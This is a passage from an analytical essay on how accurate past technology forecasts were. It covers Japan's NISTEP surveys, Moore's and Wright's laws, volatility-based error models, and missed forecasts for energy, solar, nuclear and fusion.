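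Cloning is a clearer example of a breakthrough that experts dated too late. In 1971 the median forecast for cloning laboratory animals from ordinary body cells was 2000. Researchers announced Dolly, a sheep cloned in this way, in February 1997. NISTEP had just finished polling experts for its sixth survey, and their median forecast for cloning livestock was 2015. These experts were much further off than those surveyed in 1971, although they knew far more biology.

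Yokoo partly blames the method. Because the organizers report a median, a few people who foresee a breakthrough barely affect the result. The Japanese original of Yokoo's review adds that the 1971 forecast of 2000 meant little more than that about half the experts thought cloning would eventually be possible. If so, luck explains much of why the first group's date was better.

### Why topics failed

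The panels also gave reasons for each failure. Technical difficulty was the most common overall, and its share grew with each survey. Social obstacles and lack of demand mattered more in the first two surveys, which had more topics about society.

In medicine and health, the panels cited technical problems for more than 75% of the unrealized topics across all five surveys. One example is the HIV vaccine. Another is a way to stop cancers from spreading, whose expected date experts kept postponing from one survey to the next. For some topics the panels cited social problems instead, as with the low number of organ transplants in Japan compared with Europe and the United States.

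Cost mattered much more in energy, transport and construction, and in some cases it was the most common reason forecasts were not realized. According to NISTEP, cost prevented the use of small non-polluting community cars and of fast coastal passenger networks of large hovercraft and hydrofoils. Technical problems had kept electric city cars and fully automatic train control from succeeding by 1996.

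The energy topics in the second survey also reflect its timing, soon after the oil crisis had made fuel expensive. The organizers included many alternatives to oil, such as liquid fuel from coal, but oil prices later settled and the alternatives cost too much to compete. The technical forecasts may have been reasonable, but these topics could come true only if oil stayed expensive. Other energy topics, many of them about nuclear power, failed for social reasons.

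In communications, a different technology often met the same need as the one forecast. The Japanese version of Yokoo's review gives this as the reason for about 30% of the unrealized communications topics in the fourth and fifth surveys. (The English version can be read as applying the figure to every field.) One example is a forecast of a worldwide network based on ISDN, a way of sending digital data over telephone lines.

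Failures like this make computing and communications look less predictable than they were from a user's point of view. People got international digital connections, but not the kind the topic named. Topics that described a service without naming the equipment were less likely to fail this way. In 1971, experts forecast a worldwide booking network for transport and hotels by 1980 and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. The panels could count both as realized, even though nobody had mentioned the internet. Medical topics usually named a goal, such as preventing a disease, so any method that achieved it would have made the forecast true.

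NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010) offers another explanation for the low rates in transport and energy: these fields depend on large, systematic plans, and people revise larger plans more often. Goals in medicine and life science, by contrast, stay the same for decades. This seems plausible for a railway or a power network but fits less well with the technical failures above. NISTEP did not test it by comparing large and small projects within a field.

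Stable goals also led the organizers to repeat many medical topics in survey after survey, so one advance could count as several successes. Some failed topics, such as efficient large-area solar cells and citywide traffic control, appear several times too. The 4,320 topics therefore provide much less evidence than 4,320 independent topics would.

### Why full realization fell from survey to survey

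The Institute for Future Engineering compared verdicts that judges gave about twenty years after each survey. The share of fully realized topics fell every time:

| Survey | Year judged | Fully realized | At least partly realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 64% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 71% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 71% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 68% |

For the second survey, the Institute for Future Engineering reports 63% of forecasts as partially realized. NISTEP's counts give 42% partially and 21% fully realized, so the 63% is almost certainly the total of the two.

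Changes in the questions may account for some of the fall from 28% to 10%, so the fall is not clear evidence that experts became worse at forecasting. The share of topics about widespread use rose from 19% in the first survey to 27% in the fifth. The Institute for Future Engineering notes that these topics depend on social conditions and are hard to judge, so they often end up as "partially realized."

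The shift to longer forecast horizons probably mattered more. Topics that experts expected soon made up 24% of the first survey but less than 2% of the fifth, and these short-range topics were realized much more often. In NISTEP's 1997 review of the first survey, 45% of the topics forecast for 1980 or earlier had been fully realized and 86% at least partly. For topics forecast for 1991 to 1995, which were also due by the time of the review, the figures were 9% and 35%. A survey with almost no short-range topics would therefore have a lower rate of full realization even if its respondents forecast just as well.

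But forecast horizon does not explain the gap between energy and medicine. Experts placed at least 29% of the health topics in the second survey after 1996, compared with 39% of the energy topics. This difference is much too small to account for realization rates of 83% and 24%.

The experts had some ability to recognize unlikely ideas. For each of 72 topics in the first survey, at least 30% of respondents said it would never come about. In 1996, 81% of those topics were still unrealized, compared with about 42% of all topics in the survey.

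### Experts judging their own fields

Most of these verdicts come from people who worked in the fields they judged. The energy panel for the ninth survey, for example, included employees of Tokyo Electric Power, Tokyo Gas and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. Specialists know about advances that outsiders would miss, and they may want their field to look productive, but they also know best what still does not work. The bias could therefore go in either direction, and measuring it would have required a second panel from outside each field.

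The panels also had little time to judge the old topics. NISTEP's report on the ninth survey shows that each panel had one meeting for them, in January 2010, which also covered the interim results of the new questionnaire. If the panels reconsidered all 4,320 topics, each had an average of 360 to review. Unless the members prepared extensively, many verdicts must have been quick impressions.

The record of the first survey appears inconsistent. Judges in 1989 counted 28% of its topics as fully realized, but the subcommittees in 1996 counted 26%. Technologies seldom become unrealized, so the drop must come from different judges or a different selection of topics. Differences of a few points between fields are therefore too small to take seriously, but the gap between energy and information is far larger.

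A later reassessment relied more on outside evidence. In 2022 the Institute for Future Engineering described a study for NISTEP of 1,596 topics. These included the topics from the sixth and seventh surveys, plus 147 from the fifth that earlier panels had marked as unrealized. Researchers first looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, then sent NISTEP's network of experts a questionnaire about the topics they could not settle objectively. People with experience of the forecasting surveys made the final decisions in meetings and interviews. In August 2023 NISTEP published Kuroki and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*, which evaluated topics from its past surveys.

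The reassessment again found that about 70% of the topics had come about at least in part. This is reassuring because the researchers checked for evidence and included 147 topics that had already failed once. But the Institute for Future Engineering's summary combines full and partial realization and does not separate the fields, so it does not show whether medicine's high rate remains under closer checking.

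## Why do steady trends make some technologies easier to forecast?

Albright attributes the success of Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts to the fact that computing costs were already falling steadily in 1967. Forecasters who expected the trend to continue could estimate how much a computer would cost in 2000 and then consider how people would use it. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright adds that such trends can sustain themselves, because cheaper components lower the cost of innovation and allow more people to contribute.

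Albright inferred this from a single list of forecasts. Other researchers have used records for dozens of technologies to test how well cost trends predict later costs. Their results support the general idea, but they also show that the cost of a memory chip is harder to predict than the cost of an ordinary chemical, so computing's advantage is mostly in predicting dates.

### Trends need a stable measure

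A forecaster can extend a trend only if people have measured the same thing in the same way for years. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (Bell and Gray, 1997) gives the example of memory chips. A new chip held about 1,000 bits in 1972, 4,000 in 1975 and 16,000 in 1978, so capacity was doubling every 18 months. Extending that rate to 1996 gives 64 million bits, which was the capacity of the chips introduced that year. Transistors per chip are just as easy to count, so engineers can agree on the number.

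"Better health" has no such unit. Life expectancy, survival after a diagnosis and years without disability are reasonable measures, but they can move in different directions, and each also depends on diet, smoking and income. This is partly why Albright's judges could agree about satellite broadcasts but not about new techniques for keeping fit. Biology does have some good measures, such as the cost of sequencing a human genome, which fell by more than half each year, on average, between 2001 and the mid-2010s. But nobody can calculate from that cost when doctors will cure a particular disease.

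Unit costs are harder to compare over time when the product itself changes. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the kilowatt-hour as a favorable case because it allows a fair comparison between a power station of 1920 and one of today. Even so, part of the recent cost of coal and nuclear power comes from making them cleaner and safer. Television sets are harder to compare, since a modern set does far more than an old one.

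### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. According to Bell and Gray, the doubling time lengthened to 18 months in about 1972. Researchers now use *Moore's law* more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p₀e^(μt)

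Here p₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year.

*Wright's law* is older. Theodore Wright published a study of airplane costs in 1936, which *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes as the first attempt to measure technological progress in manufactured objects. Wright kept the design fixed and looked only at how factories got better at making it, as workers gained experience and acquired better tools. Engineers still use the formula. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for example, applies it to the magnets and lasers of future fusion plants:

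Y = aX^b

In this formula, Y is the average cost of a unit, a is the cost of the first unit, X is the number of units made so far, and b is a negative number. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^b, so the cost falls by the fraction 1 − 2^b, called the learning rate. For a learning rate of 20%, b is about −0.32. At that rate, the cost after ten doublings is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of what it was.

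Each doubling of total production takes as many new units as all earlier production combined. A manufacturer that has made 1,000 units needs another 1,000 to double its total, but after 500,000 it needs another 500,000. If yearly production stays the same, the cost therefore falls more slowly each year. Under Moore's law, it keeps falling at the same rate regardless of production.

The two laws look alike when production grows steadily. Suppose cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, so that X = X₀e^(rt). Putting this into Wright's formula gives

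Y = (aX₀^b)e^(brt)

which is Moore's law with μ = br. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, checked it with records for 51 products. For solar panels, r was 0.318 and b was −0.380, so the cost should have changed by −0.121 a year in logarithmic terms. The cost record on its own also gives −0.121. For transistors, the calculation gives −0.494 and the cost record gives −0.498.

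Cumulative production can grow steadily even when yearly output is uneven, because one bad year barely changes the total ever made. Because it rises so steadily over time, researchers cannot tell from most historical records whether costs fell because people made more units or because time passed and research continued.

The two laws will give different forecasts when growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that solar and wind power would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at recent rates, so growth has to slow before then. They still consider the two laws the best statistical methods available for forecasting costs, but they leave open which of them is better.

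### Testing the laws on past costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas by hindcasting. They picked a past year, fitted each formula only to earlier data, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible starting year in the records of 62 technologies, which each covered 10 to 39 years.

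Besides Moore's law and Wright's law, the researchers tested a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a formula in which cost depends on yearly rather than cumulative production, and two combinations of these formulas. Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the main comparison. When records are short, a more flexible formula tends to fit chance fluctuations that will not recur.

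The narrow win for Wright's law overstates its practical usefulness, because the test supplied production figures that a real forecaster would have had to guess. To forecast the cost in 1990, for example, Wright's law requires the amount produced by 1990. *Forecasting Technological Innovation* (Bailey, Bui and colleagues, 2012) had also found that forecasts based on production were more accurate than those based on time. But Lafond and colleagues, who likewise assumed that future production was known, found that production-based forecasts had only a slight advantage.

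Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting formulas. The most accurate forecasts were for products such as beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminum, not computer parts. Nagy and colleagues also found exponential improvement in many industries, with computing unusual only in how fast it improved. They disagreed with Bill Gates, who had called exponential improvement rare and blamed computing for making people expect it elsewhere.

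### How forecast errors grow

Nagy and colleagues fitted a line through the whole record and extended it. If the latest cost was well above or below the line, even a forecast for the following year started with a large error. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost instead. They write y for the natural logarithm of the cost and assume that it changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift μ, plus a random shock n:

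y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, K, measures the technology's volatility. Each shock has a lasting effect on the forecast. If a silicon shortage raises the price of solar panels this year, the predicted fall next year starts from that higher price.

To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift. They then add that estimate to the latest value once for each year of the horizon, τ. New shocks will push the cost off this path, and over τ years they contribute K²τ to the expected squared error. The estimated drift will also be somewhat wrong, because the last m years may have been unusually good or bad. The expected squared error of the estimate is K²/m, and since the forecaster applies the estimate τ times, it contributes K²τ²/m. The total is

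expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast ten years ahead based on five yearly changes, the part in brackets is 10 + 20 = 30. With twenty yearly changes, it is 10 + 5 = 15. The typical error is proportional to the square root of this number, so a record four times as long reduces the error by about 29%. The part in brackets stays above 10 however long the record is. If the horizon is longer than the record, mistakes about the drift matter more than future shocks.

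In the formula, the typical forecast error is proportional to volatility, so a technology twice as volatile as another has twice the typical error at every horizon, given equally long records. Costs with low volatility are therefore easier to predict, whether they are falling quickly or slowly.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Years of faster or slower improvement tended to come in runs. The simple model ignores this, and a version that allowed for it fitted well. At the longest horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this properly.

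### Volatility in computing, energy and chemicals

The table below uses the drift and volatility that Farmer and Lafond measured. The last two columns are based on their simple formula, applied to a ten-year forecast made with twenty years of data. A factor of 2.5 means the actual cost would typically be about 2.5 times the forecast, or the forecast 2.5 times the actual cost. The final column is the logarithmic error divided by the drift, which is roughly how early or late the cost would reach the predicted level.

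| Technology | Yearly change in cost | Volatility (K) | Typical cost error | Typical timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −39% | 0.24 | factor of 2.5 | 2 years |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | −36% | 0.38 | factor of 4.4 | 3 years |
| Hard disks | −44% | 0.32 | factor of 3.5 | 2 years |
| Laser diodes | −30% | 0.29 | factor of 3.1 | 3 years |
| Solar panels | −10% | 0.15 | factor of 1.8 | 6 years |
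| Concentrating solar power | −7% | 0.07 | factor of 1.3 | 4 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | −4% | 0.05 | factor of 1.2 | 5 years |
| Geothermal electricity | −5% | 0.02 | factor of 1.1 | 2 years |
| Chemicals (median of 39) | −7% | 0.07 | factor of 1.3 | 4 years |

Computing hardware has the most volatile costs in the table, so forecasts of memory prices will usually miss by more than forecasts of a plastic's price. Farmer and Lafond found that, across all 53 technologies, those that improved faster tended to have more volatile costs. They knew of no reason to expect this in advance, but suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

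The ranking of technologies by forecast accuracy changes when the forecast is of a date rather than a price. Forecast dates are typically off by two or three years for hardware and four to six for most other technologies, because a large error in the price of a chip corresponds to only a few years of progress. Runs of good and bad years would increase all these errors by about a third. Forecasts for geothermal electricity are as accurate as those for transistors because its cost fell slowly but very steadily. If the trend itself is the only source of error, computing has a real but fairly modest advantage.

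The technologies missing from the table show a larger difference. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. All four hardware technologies passed this test, as did 39 of the 43 chemicals, but only four of the ten energy technologies did. The six that failed were crude oil, gasoline, gas pipelines, gas-fired power plants, Brazilian ethanol and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. So energy had a good unit of measurement but often had no downward trend for forecasters to extend.

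A cost without a trend can still be predictable in one sense. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years, according to Farmer and Lafond, so a forecast of no change would not have been far wrong. But this record gives no basis for predicting when coal will cost half as much, and technology forecasts are usually meant to provide that kind of date.

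The same formula provides a check on Albright's explanation. By 1967, engineers had been making integrated circuits for only about nine years. For a 33-year forecast based on nine years of data, the drift and volatility of transistor costs in the table give a typical error of a factor of about 20, equivalent to six years of cost decline. That would make a price forecast for 2000 nearly useless for planning a factory. However, the same drift implies that costs fall about 15-million-fold over the period, so Kahn and Wiener could be wrong by a factor of 20 and still be right that computers would become cheap enough for businesses to use everywhere.

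### Why fast improvement shrinks timing errors

Forecasters also make mistakes about how much performance an application needs, and here fast improvement helps much more. Suppose that performance starts at q₀ and grows at a rate g, so that after t years it is q₀e^(gt). If an application needs performance Q, it becomes possible after

t = ln(Q/q₀)/g

If an application needs c times as much performance as the forecaster thought, the wait grows by ln(c)/g, where g is the exponential rate of improvement. The delay depends only on the size of the misjudgment and the speed of improvement, not on the original level of performance or the original target.

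| Mistake about the required performance | Delay if performance doubles every two years | Delay if performance improves 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.1 | about 3 months | 3 years |
| Factor of 2 | 2 years | 23 years |
| Factor of 10 | 7 years | 78 years |

Mullins's rule allows a ten-year forecast a margin of three years. If performance doubles every two years, a forecaster can misjudge the required performance by a factor of 2.8 and still pass, but if it improves by 3% a year, an error of more than about 9% is enough to fail. Two forecasters who understand their technologies equally well could therefore get very different hit rates.

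An error in the estimated rate of improvement also moves the forecast date more when improvement is slow. At 3% a year a tenfold improvement takes 78 years, but at 4% it takes 59, so an error of one percentage point moves the date by almost two decades. If performance doubles every two years, which is about 41% a year, the same error moves the date by about seven weeks.

This assumes that forecasters misjudge requirements by about the same amount in each field, but in computing some of these mistakes have been enormous. In the 1970s, nobody knew how much computing power a machine would need to understand speech, or whether power was even the main obstacle. If performance doubles every two years, a thousandfold mistake throws a forecast off by 20 years, about as much as an 80% mistake does when performance improves by 3% a year. Gordon Bell's record fits this. *The Revolution Yet to Happen*,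 which he wrote with Gray, reports that his hardware forecasts were usually too cautious, while his forecasts of software milestones such as speech recognition tended to be too optimistic.

### Trends can stop

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, was once among the most reliable trends in computing. The technology writer Peter Coffee recalls in *Dont Sell Tech Growth Short* (2006) that in a 1995 talk he extrapolated from two Intel processors, a 16-megahertz chip sold in 1988 and a 66-megahertz chip sold in 1993. That is growth of about 33% a year, which would have taken clock speeds to 2 gigahertz in 2005 and about 580 gigahertz in 2025. Intel was selling chips of nearly 4 gigahertz by 2005, so the ten-year forecast would have been too low. But clock speeds then almost stopped rising, because faster chips produced more heat than ordinary cooling could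 remove, and in 2025 the fastest desktop processors ran at only about 6 gigahertz.

In the twenty years after 2005, manufacturers kept putting more transistors on each chip and used them to build several processors side by side. A forecast that extended the trend in transistor counts would have done well over this period, but one that extended the trend in clock speed would have been wrong by a factor of about 100, even though both trends were long, well measured and from the same industry.

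*The real cost of sequencing* (2016) explains why long trends can end like this. A trend that looks like one smooth exponential usually consists of several S-curves, one for each technique. Each technique improves slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. The trend continues only if engineers have a new technique ready when the old one levels off, and it is hard to tell from the past rate of improvement when they have run out of replacements.

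Kay argues that past trends in transport, materials and drugs would have misled a forecaster in 1966, which is a problem for Albright's explanation. If several fields had visible trends in the 1960s and only electronics kept its pace, forecasters also had to know which trends would last. Albright chose computing as the example after its trend had already lasted.

According to Vanston's *Better Forecasts, Better Plans, Better Results* (2003), extrapolation works when the forces behind a trend are well understood and fairly constant, but is of little use when they are changing. Looking at the parts of a cost separately can help. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of wind turbines fell by about 4% a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm did not fall. A forecast based only on turbine costs would miss the point at which those other costs begin to slow the fall in the total.

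### The records come from survivors

Farmer and Lafond chose technologies mainly because data were available, and Lafond and colleagues state that their sample is not representative. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken figures for cost and production, which excluded any product that failed after three years or never left the laboratory. The test therefore shows how well people could have forecast the cost of technologies that were successful enough for somebody to keep records.

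Farmer and Lafond tested whether their results depended on the choice of technologies by repeatedly discarding about half of them at random, and the results hardly changed. This suggests that no single technology had much influence on the results. The test cannot show how including failed technologies would change them, because the data contained few or no failures.

The data also cover the four fields unevenly. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of those records end around 1972, when the Boston Consulting Group published them. The only transport series covers American cars, and the nearest thing to medicine is DNA sequencing, which had the highest volatility, at 0.83. These studies can therefore be used to compare computing with energy and chemicals, but they provide almost no evidence about whether costs in transport or medicine are less predictable.

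### Forecasts that manufacturers worked to fulfill

Chipmakers also used Moore's law as a plan. Vanston reports that Intel and many others extrapolated the trend to set their research goals. In the 1990s the American industry published a shared roadmap of the chips it expected to make over roughly the next fifteen years. The roadmap gave suppliers of lenses, chemicals and machinery common dates to work toward, and a company that expected its rivals to meet those dates had a strong reason to meet them too.

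If the forecast helped bring about the result, computing's good record partly reflects coordination rather than foresight. The forecasts were still accurate, but people in other fields could not match them just by studying their data more carefully. They would also need companies able and willing to organize their work around a shared schedule.

A shared target does not guarantee success even in computing. According to Bell and Gray, the 1994 edition of the roadmap called for memory chips of 8 gigabytes, or 64 gigabits, in 2010. The largest memory chips in mass production that year held 4 gigabits, one-sixteenth as much. Medicine also has long-standing targets, such as stopping the spread of cancer, but Japanese experts repeatedly postponed the date for reaching that one. Chipmakers also had a known way of approaching their target, which was to make the same components smaller.

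### Prices do not reveal uses

In 1975 Bell, then head of research and development at the Digital Equipment Corporation, forecast that a computer system costing $1 million would sell for $8,000 in 1997. This implied a fall of about 20% a year, and it was accurate. But Bell did not foresee that mass production would lower prices further and that manufacturers would sell 100 million personal computers a year. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* lists Ken Olsen, who ran the same company, among the people who underestimated computers. Olsen doubted that anyone needed a computer at home, even though he had better access to the cost figures than almost anyone.

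Cost trends may still help forecasters decide where to look. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) argues that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had a poor record of picking breakthroughs because it emphasized new science. The paper suggests watching electronic components that are already improving quickly, because they make many other products feasible. This would probably produce a better list of candidates, but forecasters would still have to judge which ones people would want.

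Mobile telephones show how much that judgment can matter. In 1987 Vanston's firm forecast that wireless would be a major competitor to the fixed network by the late 1990s, mainly because Americans valued mobility highly, which the firm expected to attract research and investment. In 1988 wireless had fewer than a million American subscribers, and the usual view was that it would always be secondary because it was expensive. By 2000 it had more than 100 million subscribers, and many had given up their fixed lines.

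## Why have energy forecasts missed in both directions?

Most of the energy developments predicted in Japan's surveys happened late or not at all, which suggests that energy forecasters are too optimistic. Solar power is the main exception. For much of this century, official forecasters expected it to be far more expensive and much less common than it turned out to be. A single accuracy score for energy would combine these opposite errors and describe neither well. Forecasts of total energy use also matter, because governments and utilities relied on them to decide which power plants to build.

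### American energy use in 2000

Many energy studies of the 1960s and 1970s ended in the year 2000 because it was a round number. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, compared several of them with the outcome. The United States used about 103 exajoules of energy in 2000. (One exajoule is roughly the energy in 160 million barrels of oil.)

| Forecast | Published | Predicted for 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
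|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, middle projection | 1963 | 141 | +37% |
| Dupree and West, for the US government | 1972 | 201 | +95% |
| Dupree's revision | 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | +63% |

These mistakes were common. In 1979 the Department of Energy reviewed dozens of such forecasts, and actual energy use turned out to be at the very bottom of their range.

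Dupree and West assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year, about as fast as in the previous two decades. Their figures imply that energy use started at about 75 exajoules, which means it actually grew by an average of only about 1.2% a year. Over 28 years, that difference made the forecast almost twice actual use.

For decades, American energy use had risen in step with economic output, and forecasters expected this to continue. Then Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in 1973, oil prices rose, and people began to pay attention to efficiency. The economy also grew more slowly than before. But unforeseen prices cannot be the whole explanation, because Hudson and Jorgenson, who published six years after the embargo, assumed oil and electricity prices close to those of 2000 and their total was still 63% too high. Craig and colleagues cite later work showing that models of this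 kind give the right total only with prices several times higher than the real ones. The researchers behind that work blame the models' inability to represent technology that improves in response to events. If they are right, the forecasts were too high partly because forecasters underestimated how much energy-using machines would improve.

A forecast of the total could also be right by luck. The 1963 study was almost exactly right about 1980, because it underestimated growth before the embargo and overestimated it afterwards. In 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins published a scenario that came very close to the total for 2000. But his scenario showed energy use falling by then, when it was rising by 1.7% a year. He also expected renewable sources to supply about 26% of the total, but they supplied 7%.

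Analysts who counted appliances sometimes did better than those who extended trends. By the late 1970s nearly every household in California's Sacramento valley had air conditioning, so few households were left to buy it. The California Energy Commission used this kind of reasoning and correctly predicted that growth in electricity demand would slow.

### Solar power

In 2009, the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, 14 years early, and had more than 2,000 gigawatts by 2025.

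Forecasts of solar costs have been too high. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had made them using integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and climate together and inform the United Nations' climate panel. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and the largest was under 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year.

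Over ten years, these rates compound into very different prices. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would cost $77 in 2020 under the average projection and $54 under a fall of 6% a year, but the actual price fell to about $20. The average projection was nearly four times too high. Extending the long-run decline of about 12% a year would have given $28. The long-run rate has a slight advantage in this comparison because it partly reflects the 2010s themselves, but an error of 40% is well within the range that Farmer and Lafond's formula gives for solar panels over ten years.

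The modeling teams and the IEA usually call their figures projections of what would happen under stated policies, rather than forecasts. This is a reasonable defense of a low capacity figure if governments later introduce unannounced subsidies. It works less well for costs, because the projections were too high even in scenarios with the strictest climate policies.

Way and colleagues suggest that much of the error came from limits that modelers put on their models. In these models, lower costs lead to more construction, which lowers costs further. To prevent an implausible boom, modelers cap the speed of construction or set a minimum cost. Solar costs have repeatedly fallen below these minimums. A cap that is too tight holds down projected construction, which also keeps the projected cost high.

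Forecasters have only partly corrected the bias. According to *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), many projections for solar panels and batteries were still too pessimistic. In November 2026, Baumgärtner and Farmer reported that the cost of panels and the other costs of building a solar plant had each fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. In 1980 a wind farm cost less than a tenth as much to build as a solar plant of the same capacity, but it now costs slightly more on average.

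### Nuclear power and fusion

In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply about half of American electricity by 2000, but they supplied about a fifth. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected more than 3,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000, about ten times the actual 350.

The American forecast combined several optimistic assumptions. The commission assumed that electricity use would keep growing as it had in the past, that nuclear power would supply a rising share of it, and that reactors would become cheaper. The engineer Chauncey Starr likewise assumed that the share of energy used to make electricity would keep rising, reaching 50% by 2000. The actual share was 33%. Applying Starr's 50% to Dupree and West's total would have meant about 100 exajoules going into power stations in 2000, three times the real amount.

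Craig and colleagues describe the 1962 forecast as an attempt to sell nuclear power. The attempt partly succeeded because utilities subsidized early orders and the government limited the industry's liability for accidents. But after the oil shocks, electricity demand grew by only a few percent a year. Reactor costs did not fall as predicted despite the official target, whereas chipmakers' published targets helped Moore's law come true. By the 1980s, new American reactor orders had disappeared.

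Nuclear costs have risen worldwide, but *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) cites evidence from South Korea that builders in one country can learn to build reactors more cheaply. A 1960s forecast that reactors would get cheaper could therefore have come true, but only under conditions that most countries did not provide.

Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms, has the longest delays. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. On a generous reading, this came true in December 2022, when a fuel capsule at the National Ignition Facility in California released 3.15 megajoules after lasers delivered 2.05 to the target. That is a timing error of +47 years. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, far more than the capsule released,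 and no fusion plant yet supplies a grid.

Some fusion forecasts depended on funding. A 1976 US government plan gave dates between about 1990 and 2005 for a demonstration reactor, with earlier dates for larger budgets. It gave no date for the smallest budget, and Congress later spent less than that, so the forecast was arguably never tested. But the dates also assumed that physicists could solve problems they had not yet solved, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from low budgets and how much from the difficulty of the physics.

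### A solar cell that never arrived

Solar power has sometimes fallen short of forecasts. In 1977, Japanese experts forecast that by 1995 somebody would develop a solar-cell material that converted more than 20% of sunlight into electricity and cost at most a thousandth of the 1977 price. By 1995, costs had fallen far less than that.

Later surveys specified amorphous silicon, whose atoms lack the regular arrangement of a crystal. Manufacturers can deposit it in thin layers, which uses much less silicon. In 1982 experts expected amorphous cells with an efficiency above 8% to be in practical use by 1990, and they were right. In 1987 they forecast large-area amorphous cells with an efficiency above 20% by 1998, and in 1992 they moved the date to 2004. Yokoo reports that these cells still did not exist at the 2009 review because of technical difficulties.

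The organizers kept the topic until the eighth survey in 2005. For the ninth, they replaced it with one on low-cost, large-area thin-film cells of at least 20% efficiency and no longer specified the material. Experts expected the technology by 2019 and its widespread use by 2027.

Meanwhile, manufacturers kept improving ordinary crystalline silicon. Researchers had seen amorphous silicon as a cheap alternative, but crystalline panels became cheap too, and by the 2020s many commercial ones were more than 20% efficient. The amorphous silicon topic counts as a failure in two successive surveys, although buyers could get the large, efficient and inexpensive panel that the experts had wanted from it. Forecasters who extrapolated the cost of solar power as a whole did not have to predict which material would succeed. Way and colleagues point out that a technology's cost can be predictable even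 when the inventions that will lower it are not.

### Experts against trend models

The best direct comparison of expert judgment with cost trends is *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021), which compares both kinds of forecast with actual costs in 2019. The expert forecasts came from surveys between 2007 and 2016 that asked energy specialists for a range of likely future costs. The trend forecasts were made from past data with four models, which tied costs either to time or to the amount built.

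Enough data existed to compare expert and model forecasts with actual costs for six technologies. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists them as nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyzer, which split water to make hydrogen. The actual cost fell within the models' 5th-to-95th percentile range much more often than within the experts'. The models' middle estimate was also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But both methods usually underestimated progress, with middle estimates above the actual cost for five of the six.

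The experts' ranges were too narrow as well as too high. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the models. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict that costs will fall 80% in ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast. Fear of ridicule could explain cautious middle estimates, but an expert who fears ridicule could still give a wide range, so overconfidence probably played a part too.

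Six technologies over at most ten years make a small test, and their outcomes were not independent. Governments supported several at the same time, and the researchers think that policy and market changes across the energy sector explain why costs fell faster than either method predicted. They caution in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that models may not beat experts in most cases. Models also need past data, so they are of little use for a technology that nobody has built in quantity.

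Experts may be more useful if researchers ask them to rate a technology's characteristics rather than forecast its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much its design must change from site to site. Researchers then use the record of technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast costs will fall. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%, but the researchers chose these cases after the costs were known.

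### From one cost curve to the whole energy system

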